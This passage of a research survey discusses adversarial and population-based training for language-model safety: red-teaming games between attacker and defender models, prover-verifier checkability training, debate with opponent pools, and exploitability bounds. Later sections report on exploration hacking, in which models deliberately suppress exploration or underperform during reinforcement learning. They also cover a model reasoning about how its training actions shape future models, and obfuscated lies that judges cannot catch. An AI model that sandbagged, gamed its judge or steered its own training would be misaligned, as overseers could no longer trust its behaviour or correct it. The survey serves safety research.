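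Plain self-play has also worked on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game in seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. As with AlphaStar, these results show that the program is very strong but don't measure how exploitable it is.

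Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) raise the most important objection for language games in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. They point out that good moves are easy to find by chance in Rudolph and colleagues' games. To make good moves harder to find, they changed small card games so that players had to walk across a grid to a particular square to make each move, and forfeited the game if they didn't arrive in time. When the walk required 20 correct steps, policy gradient self-play learned nothing useful in Goofspiel, and its exploitability stayed at about 12 on the summed measure.

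Lanier and colleagues could see this failure because they had designed the games so that exact exploitability was easy to compute. An attacker with the same difficulty would also have forfeited, just like the frozen policy. It would have gained nothing, so the estimated exploitability would have been zero.

### What a fair test needs

The attacker should be stronger than the oracle used in training. If PSRO stopped because its oracle found no improvement, repeating the same search will probably find none. In the larger games, Yu and colleagues trained their attackers for 10,000 updates, the same number as in each round of training. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attackers in the video-game tests and all four methods under attack used deep Q-learning. A stronger test could give the attacker more episodes, a larger network or a different starting point.

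Using several kinds of attack also helps, as the poker results show. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a test with three attackers. Two learned by different policy gradient methods, and the third looked one step ahead. All three had a budget of 50,000 simulated games, and the paper reports the best result as a lower bound on exploitability. The developer should retest the winning attack in new games before reporting its gain, as with new policies chosen for their scores.

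A failed attack is stronger evidence that a player is hard to exploit if the same attacker has succeeded elsewhere. Naboulsi compared a trained attacker's results with exact exploitability in a smaller auction before using the attacker in one too large to solve. Researchers can also test an attacker on an early version of the same player. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that attackers won about one point per round against a Liar's Poker program that had trained for only 10,000 steps. If an attacker can't beat even an early version, its failure against the final one is very weak evidence of the player's strength.

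A report should state the attacker's training budget and show how the gain grows with it. Suppose attacks with 100,000, one million and ten million episodes gain 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15 against one player, and 0.14, 0.15 and 0.15 against another. The largest attack gains the same amount against both, but the first player's exploitability is probably well above 0.15, because the gain is still rising. The second curve is more reassuring, though a different kind of attack could still do better. A curve that stays at zero is the hardest to interpret, because the player may be strong or the attacker may never have won a game to learn from, as in chess.

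The amount of training an attacker needs is also informative, because it can distinguish between equally exploitable players. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess player with one obscure weakness is as exploitable as one who always resigns, since a best response beats both every time.

### Applying the test to language games

The lower bound still holds when the players are language models. A developer can freeze a critic, train a new generator against it, and measure how much more often the new generator wins. The developer can then add a successful attack to the population and continue training.

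But the gain alone doesn't show that the attacker won by lying. The attacker might have found better true answers or explained them more clearly, and exploitability counts those improvements too. To test honesty, the developer needs questions with known answers and a record of how often the attacker wins with a false one. The judge also needs checking because, like the scoring rule in Go, it may declare a winner that people would not. Finding such a flaw would still be useful, but training a better critic might not fix it.

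Calibration is harder for language models than for poker, because nobody can compute a language model's exact exploitability. A developer could plant a known weakness in a model and see whether the attacker finds it. Finding it would show that the attacker can find weaknesses of that kind, but the ones that matter may be harder to find.

The ranking of training methods may not carry over either. Players in the board games choose among at most nine cells, so players moving at random soon try every move, while a good lie may take hundreds of well-chosen words. Language models don't start from random play, which should help, but an attacker built from the same pretrained model as the frozen player may share its blind spots.

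Lanier and colleagues solved their exploration problem by starting many training games from positions recorded in earlier games, so that players could learn what to do on a distant square before learning to reach it. The recorded players chose their moves at random, but they knew how to walk to the right square. A similar method could help an attacker in a debate, which could start from transcripts in which someone has already made a promising false claim and learn to defend it.

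The final measurement still has to begin at the start of the debate, since an attacker may be able to defend a claim it could never have introduced successfully. Training only from recorded positions can also teach a player the wrong odds. In a game that Lanier and colleagues built to show this, this training left exploitability above 1.4. Starting half of the games from the beginning and telling the players which kind of game they were in largely solved the problem.

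## Populations of adversaries in language-model safety and oversight training

Developers already train language models against other language models that try to defeat them. Some methods keep a population of past adversaries, as PSRO does, while others train only against the newest one. The methods also differ in whether they solve a restricted game, how they find responses and who scores the outcome. The most direct use of PSRO is in red teaming, where people or programs attack a model to find inputs that lead to harmful output.

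### Red teaming with two populations

An attacker that trains against one fixed defender tends to become repetitive. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 78% of such an attacker's prompts were about just two crimes. The paper's Gamified Red Teaming Solver keeps a population of attackers (the red team) and a population of defenders (the blue team).

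Each game is a conversation with three rounds. The first attack comes from a human-written dataset, and the red team writes the other two. A toxicity model gives harmful replies from the blue team positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The red team's payoff is this score plus a bonus for attacks that differ in meaning from those of other attackers. The blue team's payoff is the negative of the red team's, so the game is zero-sum.

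The rest of the method is PSRO, with an equilibrium of the payoff table as the meta-strategy and PPO as the oracle. Ma and colleagues first fine-tune a model to attack, then start every new attacker from it, so PPO doesn't have to find this behaviour by chance. The players and the toxicity model each have three billion parameters. After 15 rounds there are 16 models on each side, and the last round adds 31 pairings to the table.

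Over those rounds, the success rate of the human-written attacks fell from 52% to 1%. The final red team's attacks worked about 10% of the time against the final blue team and 70% of the time against the original blue team. The original red team's attacks worked 40% of the time against the original blue team.

Ma and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders the usual way, against one fixed opponent, and tested them against players from the populations. Positive scores in the table mean the red team won.

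| Red team | Blue team | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | Trained against that opponent | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against a fixed opponent | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed opponent | That opponent | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed opponent | From the population | −6.90 |

A defender that had beaten its own training partner lost to an attacker from the population, and the same happened with the roles reversed. This resembles the overfitting that Lanctot and colleagues measured in laser tag. The result shows that training against an adapting opponent helps, but not that the opponent has to come from a population, because the comparison includes no single attacker and defender trained against each other.

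They report that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 toxicity points, a large drop, though for language models any such figure is only a lower bound on the true exploitability. They also prove that the method approaches an equilibrium, but only for an idealised version that moves the current strategy a small step towards each new response, as fictitious play does. The proof assumes that each response maximises the payoff plus the diversity bonus, apart from errors that fade over time, and that the bonus shrinks to zero. PPO does not guarantee responses this good.

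Ma and colleagues offer another argument for populations. They found that the spread of payoffs grew and then shrank during training, which they interpret as a sign that the game has many rock-paper-scissors cycles at middling levels of skill and few near the top. A population helps in such games because it keeps an answer to each strategy in a cycle. But payoffs can also spread out because some players are stronger than others, so the change in spread is weak evidence of cycles.

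The result also depends on the toxicity model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that its scores become invalid when the players' text differs too much from its training data. The model also ignores helpfulness, so a blue team could score well by refusing everything. The researchers measured helpfulness separately and found that training on conversations of three or more rounds preserved it better than training on one or two rounds.

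### Training one attacker and one defender together

Several later methods drop the payoff table and let the two sides adapt to each other continuously. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The defender answers, and safety classifiers judge the exchange. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The harmless requests are there to stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

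Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker's and defender's policies are in a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. In their theoretical game, a reward model scores each reply between −1 and 1, and the defender maximizes the score while the attacker minimizes it. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores zero and treat any score of at least zero as safe.

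This follows from the security property of equilibrium strategies. A defender who always refuses gets zero against every attacker, so the value of the game to the defender is at least zero. An equilibrium defender gets at least that value against every attacker, including one who always sends the same prompt, so its expected score on that prompt is at least zero.

By the same reasoning, if an approximate equilibrium has exploitability ε, the defender's expected score on every prompt is at least −ε. This is stronger than a bound on the average over many prompts, because the attacker can choose the prompt on which the defender scores worst. But a language model samples its replies, so the theorem bounds only their average score on each prompt. A model that gave an excellent reply scoring 1 half the time and a harmful reply scoring −1 the other half would still average zero.

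The theorem also requires an equilibrium of the full game, with every prompt available to the attacker. In training, the attacker has to start from requests in a dataset and preserve their intent, so a rare weakness barely changes the average reward. The training rewards also include terms for correct formatting and for preserving the request's intent, so the game isn't exactly zero-sum. A response counts as safe if the reward model scores it as safe. Liu and colleagues say reaching an exact equilibrium is hard in practice and treat the theorem as a motivation for the method.

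In experiments with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the jointly trained attacker's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender. Attack success against models that had already received safety training fell by up to 95%.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, disagree with two features of Self-RedTeam. They use separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum reward, because an attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A language-model judge chooses the better of two replies, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring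 each reply.

They also show that, in an idealised version of the game, the defender's best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. The defender sees the prompt before answering, unlike the checker in our earlier example, who has to choose a check without knowing the lie. So a defender that could learn a separate reply to every prompt wouldn't need to randomise against a mixture of attackers. A real network has to generalise from its training prompts, so the attacker that supplies them matters. The idealised version also assumes that the defender can tell a disguised harmful request from a harmless one.

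AdvGame generates its training data with models whose parameters are a running average, in which each update gives the newest parameters a weight of γ and the previous average a weight of 1 − γ. This makes training more stable, but an average of parameters is not a population, because an old attacker's parameters can still influence the average after its attack has disappeared.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce AdvGRPO, which uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps while the other stays frozen, and GPT-4.1 scores the results. The attacker trains alone first because defenders otherwise dominate, as weak attacks are easy to deflect. Without this initial training, attack success on one benchmark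 rose from 22% to 32% on average, though results varied widely between runs.

They compared the three methods using the same 7-billion-parameter defender. The first four columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on different benchmarks, and the last gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
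|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

AdvGame was the safest overall but refused more harmless requests than AdvGRPO. A larger attacker produced a safer defender. These benchmarks use fixed sets of prompts, so they measure how well a defence generalises to known attacks, not how well it would withstand an attacker trained against it.

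None of the three methods solves a restricted game or keeps a population. Among the special cases of PSRO in the earlier table, they are close to independent reinforcement learning, which puts all the weight on the opponent still in training. Their results show that a defender can improve a great deal without a population. But AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, and two techniques for keeping its word choices varied didn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why the defender did worse on DAN, whose attacks are unlike the ones it trained on. They suggest rewarding new strategies and training against a varied pool of defenders, as Ma and colleagues' older method does. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 method that does use population-based training to defend against prompt injection.

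### Checkability training

In red teaming, the defender has to avoid harmful output. An oversight game should also produce answers that a weaker verifier can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them as training progressed, and late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible.

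Their alternative is checkability training. It uses one large model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier, and each round has four steps:

1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, in equal shares. Balance each share so that half the solutions are right and half are wrong.
2. Train a new verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using the known answers as labels.
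3. Train a new prover against this verifier with PPO. Half the time its prompt assigns it a helpful role, and the other half a sneaky one. The helpful prover should write convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover convincing wrong ones.
4. Add solutions from the new prover to the mixture and start the next round.

Both models restart from their original parameters each round. Only the verifier's training data changes, and the amount of data stays the same. The method therefore keeps no old verifiers and needs only text from the old provers.

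The verifier compares pairs of solutions to the same problem. If V is its score for a solution, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the right solution scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. A small extra term keeps the scores centred near zero.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its group. A solution with a below-average score gets −1. An above-average solution gains the amount by which it exceeds the average if it fits the assigned role, and loses that amount otherwise. A sneaky prover therefore gains by making a wrong solution convincing and is penalised for a convincing correct one.

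Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised the prover's role by giving a constant penalty to any solution that didn't fit it. The sneaky prover then quickly learned to be wrong but became convincing more slowly, and later verifiers didn't consistently become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise wrong solutions by their style without learning to find the mistakes. An adversary that is easy to identify is of little use for training, even if it stays in the population.

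The verifier and prover train on separate halves of the problems. This guards against a practical version of a failure that Anil and colleagues call the trivial verifier, which knows the problem before choosing its rule and so can answer correctly without learning to check anything. They also found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, which supports using a sneaky role.

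### How robust the verifiers became

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. This may have been partly because the same network played both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, these attackers succeeded within 8,000 steps only in the first round. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

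This measures how much search an attack requires, not exploitability. An attack that takes 7,000 steps to succeed may fool the verifier as completely as one that takes 1,000. Kirchner and colleagues say that their attacks are far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover. They also chose the mixture of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness increased at one verifier size, so the increase at that size is partly a result of that choice. The results at other sizes are better evidence.

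The weakest and strongest verifiers did badly. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. A verifier as powerful as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Poor training settings could also explain both results.

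The benefits partly carried over to people. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. Contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes had become subtler, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

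Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax and suggest that one model could solve the problem while another explains the solution.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee follow this suggestion in their decoupled prover–verifier game. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and its prompt includes the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

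If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. Rewarding it for making that answer convincing would train it to deceive, so Kim and Lee reverse the reward in these cases. Among faithful translations that score above average, more convincing ones then earn less reward. The known answers serve as labels for this reward and for training the verifier.

As in checkability training, all the trained models start afresh each round, and the verifier learns from stored outputs of earlier translators. But outputs from round i have a weight in the mixture proportional to 2^i. After round 2, the outputs from rounds 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

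On a test set of 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator 56.9%. An ordinary prover–verifier game reached only 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. Another possible reason for the ordinary game's low score, according to Kim and Lee, is that its prover had no space to reason before writing its proof.

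The evidence that the explanations became easier to check is weaker. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee report only these two rounds. They observed that the explanations became shorter and more structured but didn't test them on people.

### Closer to fictitious play than to double oracle

Neither method matches old provers with old verifiers to build a payoff table, so neither has a restricted game to solve. A prover's weight in the mixture depends only on when it was trained. The table shows the weights after five rounds if each method kept its own rules, with self-play included for comparison. Rounds are numbered from 0, which is the original prover or translator.

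| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability training | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Decoupled game | 3% | 6% | 13% | 26% | 52% |
| Self-play | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In fictitious play, each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far, weighted equally. Kim and Lee instead discount older rounds, so a lie's share of the training data roughly halves every round. A trick that had made up half the data would make up about one part in 2,000 after ten more rounds. If the verifier starts to lose its ability to detect that trick, the data may contain too few examples to restore it. Equal weights preserve old tricks better, but new ones have less influence as the number of rounds grows. By round 99, the newest prover would supply only 1% of the data.

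Double oracle would set the weights by how the provers perform against the known verifiers. A prover whose tricks no longer fool any of them could drop to zero weight, while an old prover that is still effective could keep a large weight. The weights are harder to calculate here because the game isn't zero-sum, so the restricted game could have several equilibria with different payoffs.

Only the verifier's training resembles fictitious play. Each new prover trains against the latest verifier alone, as in iterated best response. This could cause problems if the verifier has limited capacity. Suppose the checker in our earlier example always looks for the most common lie so far, and the answerer responds only to the checker's current choice. The answerer can always find a lie that the checker isn't looking for, and earns 1 in every round. The checker could make every lie unprofitable by choosing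 among all three checks with equal probability, but it never does so because it always responds to the history with a single check.

A verifier network can look for many mistakes in the same solution, so the latest one may be able to catch every mistake in its training data. But if learning to catch one kind of mistake makes it miss another, a developer would do better to keep several verifiers and choose among them at random. The provers would then have to train against the whole mixture.

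### Opponent pools in debate

A debate has no known answers to use as labels, and each player's reward depends on the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle, with honest debaters forgetting how to expose lies, and they mentioned a pool of opponents from different stages of training as a remedy. They wrote that a pool sometimes works, but isn't guaranteed to and isn't always necessary. Their example was AlphaGo, whose first version used an opponent pool but whose later versions didn't.

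They also distinguish two ways debate might stay safe. The debaters might remain honest throughout training, or the game might quickly correct any that start to lie. The two can conflict, because debaters who are always honest get no practice at correcting lies. Once the current debaters have become honest, a pool could provide that practice by bringing back earlier debaters that lied.

Two searches of arXiv found no debate training from 2025 or 2026 that uses such a pool of opponents. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews recent debate training, including self-play that made judges more accurate, a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues that improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, and the work of Kenton and colleagues. The paper doesn't mention opponent pools and describes preventing exploitation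 of the judge as an open challenge.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each saved version of the generator with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and each saved critic with generators chosen the same way. Both roles improved at first, but after about 40% of training the win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear cycling.

This is encouraging, but the matched versions were only 5% of the training run apart. If the critic gradually lost the ability to counter a trick from much earlier, these comparisons might not reveal it. A fuller test, like the one for AlphaStar, would match the final critic with generators from the whole run and check whether any old false solution wins again.

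A small pool of earlier generators would be easy to add to this form of debate. The critic writes its critique after reading a finished solution, so a developer could store solutions from earlier generators and include some in the critic's training without running those generators again. In the longer version, where the generator replies to the critique, an old generator would have to run to write the reply, because its stored solution doesn't include a response to a new critique.

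In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training the generator against a frozen critic worked no better than using the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to learn too. A pool of opponents should therefore supplement the current opponent, as it did for AlphaStar.

Adding critics to a pool also doesn't correct the judge's errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. If the judge believes such claims, keeping the critics that make them in the pool may teach the generator to answer them, but may also teach it to bluff better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* proposes using several judges and cites work suggesting that varied juries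 may reduce the risk that systematic errors let dishonest debaters win.

### The case for keeping a population

The simplest reason to keep old adversaries is that their lies stay in training after the generator has changed. In self-play, the critic sees an old lie only if the current generator still tells it. As the critic gets better at catching a lie, the generator is rewarded less for telling it, so the critic gets less practice at catching it. Storing the lie lets the critic keep practicing, and this takes few resources when the adversary's move is a piece of text.

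False solutions stored from earlier rounds also make good tests for each new verifier. A developer can have the verifier score all of them and check whether it accepts any that an earlier verifier rejected. To keep the test fair, the developer should hold some solutions from each round out of training.

Another advantage of training a verifier on a fixed set of labelled solutions is that it is ordinary supervised learning. The opponents don't change during training, and every example comes with the correct verdict, so the verifier doesn't have to discover successful behaviour by trial and error.

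This also partly solves the problem of certifying how good a response is, because a verifier's average loss can't be lower than zero. If a verifier's average loss on new samples from the stored mixture is 0.02, then, apart from sampling error, no other verifier could improve on it by more than 0.02 against that mixture. The developer therefore knows, without an exact search, that the verifier is an ε-best response with ε = 0.02.

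The same argument rarely helps with the prover. A sneaky prover's best possible result is a false solution that the verifier always accepts, so a trained prover that never fools the verifier could be as far from that result as the payoffs allow. In checkability training, we can therefore measure how well the verifier responds to the lies found so far, but not how close the sneaky prover came to finding the best lie.

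The bound also requires correct labels. Kirchner and colleagues could compare every final answer with a known one, and they expect the method to be less useful where true answers are too difficult or expensive to obtain. They hope that training on problems with known answers will generalise to problems without them, but they tested only one dataset. If a developer used a judge's verdicts as labels instead, a low loss would show only that the verifier agrees with the judge, even when a lie has fooled the judge.

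## How a winning dishonest strategy can stay out of the population

A verifier can learn to reject every lie in its training data and still accept a lie that training never produced. More search helps if the earlier search was too weak, but not if the model is avoiding the lie or the judge can't recognise it as one.

### Behaviour that the base model almost never samples

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new solutions or only makes it choose its existing ones more often. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, coding and puzzles, where a program can check the answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

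*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On a competition test, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained one could.

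Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They find that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, does add new ones. Part of their evidence is thin, because they checked whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions on only two problems. But if the conclusion also holds for deception, an oracle based on reinforcement learning will mostly return lies that the pretrained model already tells occasionally.

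One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a solution only if another model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. By this measure, a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found few lucky guesses. The objection also matters less for lies, because a debater earns reward by convincing the judge, whether or not the argument is sound.

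Wen and colleagues also prove that if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, training makes sound reasoning more common. The same proof applies to debate, where it shows that if misleading arguments win more often than honest ones, training makes misleading arguments more common. But the proof assumes that the model makes many attempts at each question. If it makes eight, and a misleading argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, the argument will turn up on fewer than 1 question in 1,000.

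In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the models they started from, question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
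| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo, 1 billion (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

All the models tested lost more questions than they gained. These losses also matter for PSRO, because a new attacker that starts from an already trained model may be unable to tell some lies that the base model could. A developer should therefore start some attackers from the base model.

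Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such losses can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. An oracle could similarly focus its training on opponents it hasn't yet beaten, much as AlphaStar did when choosing past players to train against.

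Training can also make a long solution reachable by making its steps more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) examines tasks that base models failed in all 128 attempts, and explains later successes by how errors compound across steps. A solution with 20 steps that each succeed 70% of the time works about once in 1,250 attempts. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, it works more than once in three. Training on other arguments could therefore enable a model to produce a long and complicated lie that it has never practised.

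The evidence on how far such recombination goes is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that, in an arithmetic puzzle, trained models combined familiar steps into arrangements they hadn't seen in training, though some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on individual mathematical skills, but near-zero accuracy in most settings that required a new kind of strategy.

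*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that training first narrows a model's range and then widens it if it continues long enough. Other results don't fit this pattern neatly. ProRL was designed for long training but still lost more than it gained. On two of Wu and colleagues' tests, it gained coverage partway through training and then lost it.

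These experiments show that reward can rise while the range of behaviour shrinks, so a developer who wants varied lies has to measure that range separately from reward. Because the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, they don't show what the largest current training runs can find.

### Exploration hacking

A model may also avoid a strategy it is capable of. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking as a model strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Under their formal definition, the model almost never produces the behaviour that the developer wants to reinforce, even though it has the ability to. That ability, which distinguishes avoidance from inability, might show up under a slightly different prompt or after a small change to the model's parameters.

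Avoidance works because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. In GRPO, for example, if every attempt in a group avoids the better strategy and gets the same reward, the rewards provide no learning signal.

Sometimes the reward curve stays flat and the run looks like a failure. Jang and colleagues also describe a partial form in which the model earns high rewards while avoiding particular behaviours. The partial form would be harder to notice in debate. A critic could win most of its debates without ever using one kind of objection, or an answerer could save its best lie for deployment. In the game between the answerer and the checker, training ends with a checker that never learned to look for lie D, whether the answerer can't find D or avoids it.

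Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on some coding and biology tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden ability. Some models recovered, but others kept underperforming on those tasks throughout the run while performing normally on other tasks. Another language model, used as a monitor, could tell these resistant models apart from models that lacked the ability. Supervised training on good examples also restored performance quickly, because it doesn't rely on the model to explore.

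This shows that models can resist, but not that they learn to do so by themselves. The researchers had trained these models to resist, and many wrote down their reasons for underperforming, which made them easier to catch. Jang and colleagues also tested leading models without this training. When they had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they found that information in their environment than when a prompt supplied it. The main obstacle to resisting was acting consistently on this reasoning.

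Some of the reasoning has since appeared without prompting. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, in its written reasoning, occasionally considered that training might reinforce its current actions and so affect later models. The researchers were evaluating the model at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They weren't trying to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

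The finding shows two of the things exploration hacking would need: awareness of training and a tendency to reason about its effects. The transcripts came from evaluations, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 altered the outcome of a training run. In the published examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so the finding doesn't show that it was protecting harmful ones. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

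Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes similar reasoning in one of its models. By the end of training, this reasoning was so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators should therefore search transcripts from the whole training run, not only test the finished model. Such a search could reveal avoidance only if it leaves a trace in the text.

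### Flaws that neither debater can find

Sometimes training finds a lie, but the judge scores it as honest or as a draw. Debate researchers have closely studied one version of this, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows Bob that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one claim is false. To know which, Bob would have to factor the number, which is far beyond any known method on ordinary computers. If the rules make Bob challenge one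 claim and he guesses, he picks the false one in one debate out of 1,000 on average.

In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob won by saying which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Here he knows the conclusion is false but can't win that way. The judge could run the fast test too, but most disputed questions have no such test.

Better search doesn't fix this, because the payoffs are wrong. Suppose we add a lie E to the game between the answerer and the checker, and no check can find its flaw. If the judge counts E as a win, E earns 1 against every check. Double oracle with exact best responses will find E and stop with an answerer who always tells it, and exploitability will be zero. If the judge calls E a draw, it earns 0, the same as honesty. An oracle that prefers old strategies in a tie will then leave E out of the population. The answerer ends up honest, but it would lose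 nothing by switching to E later.

An opponent with unlimited computing power could find the flaw, so the result depends on which strategies we include in the full game. In theory, debate can have honest equilibria when the players have unlimited computing power and still lack them for any pair of models that a developer could train.

In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, now assigns each a probability of being true. In the example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. These estimates allow for one false claim, so Bob doesn't have to accept Alice's conclusion. Alice can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

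Buhl and colleagues, who build their safety case around this protocol, explain that it assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. If a question isn't stable, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. Alice could also cheat more simply by using a term in different senses in different subclaims, since a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Debates with cross-examination can catch this inconsistency, and Buhl and colleagues hope future protocols will combine the two approaches.

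### Deployed models that search harder than the oracle

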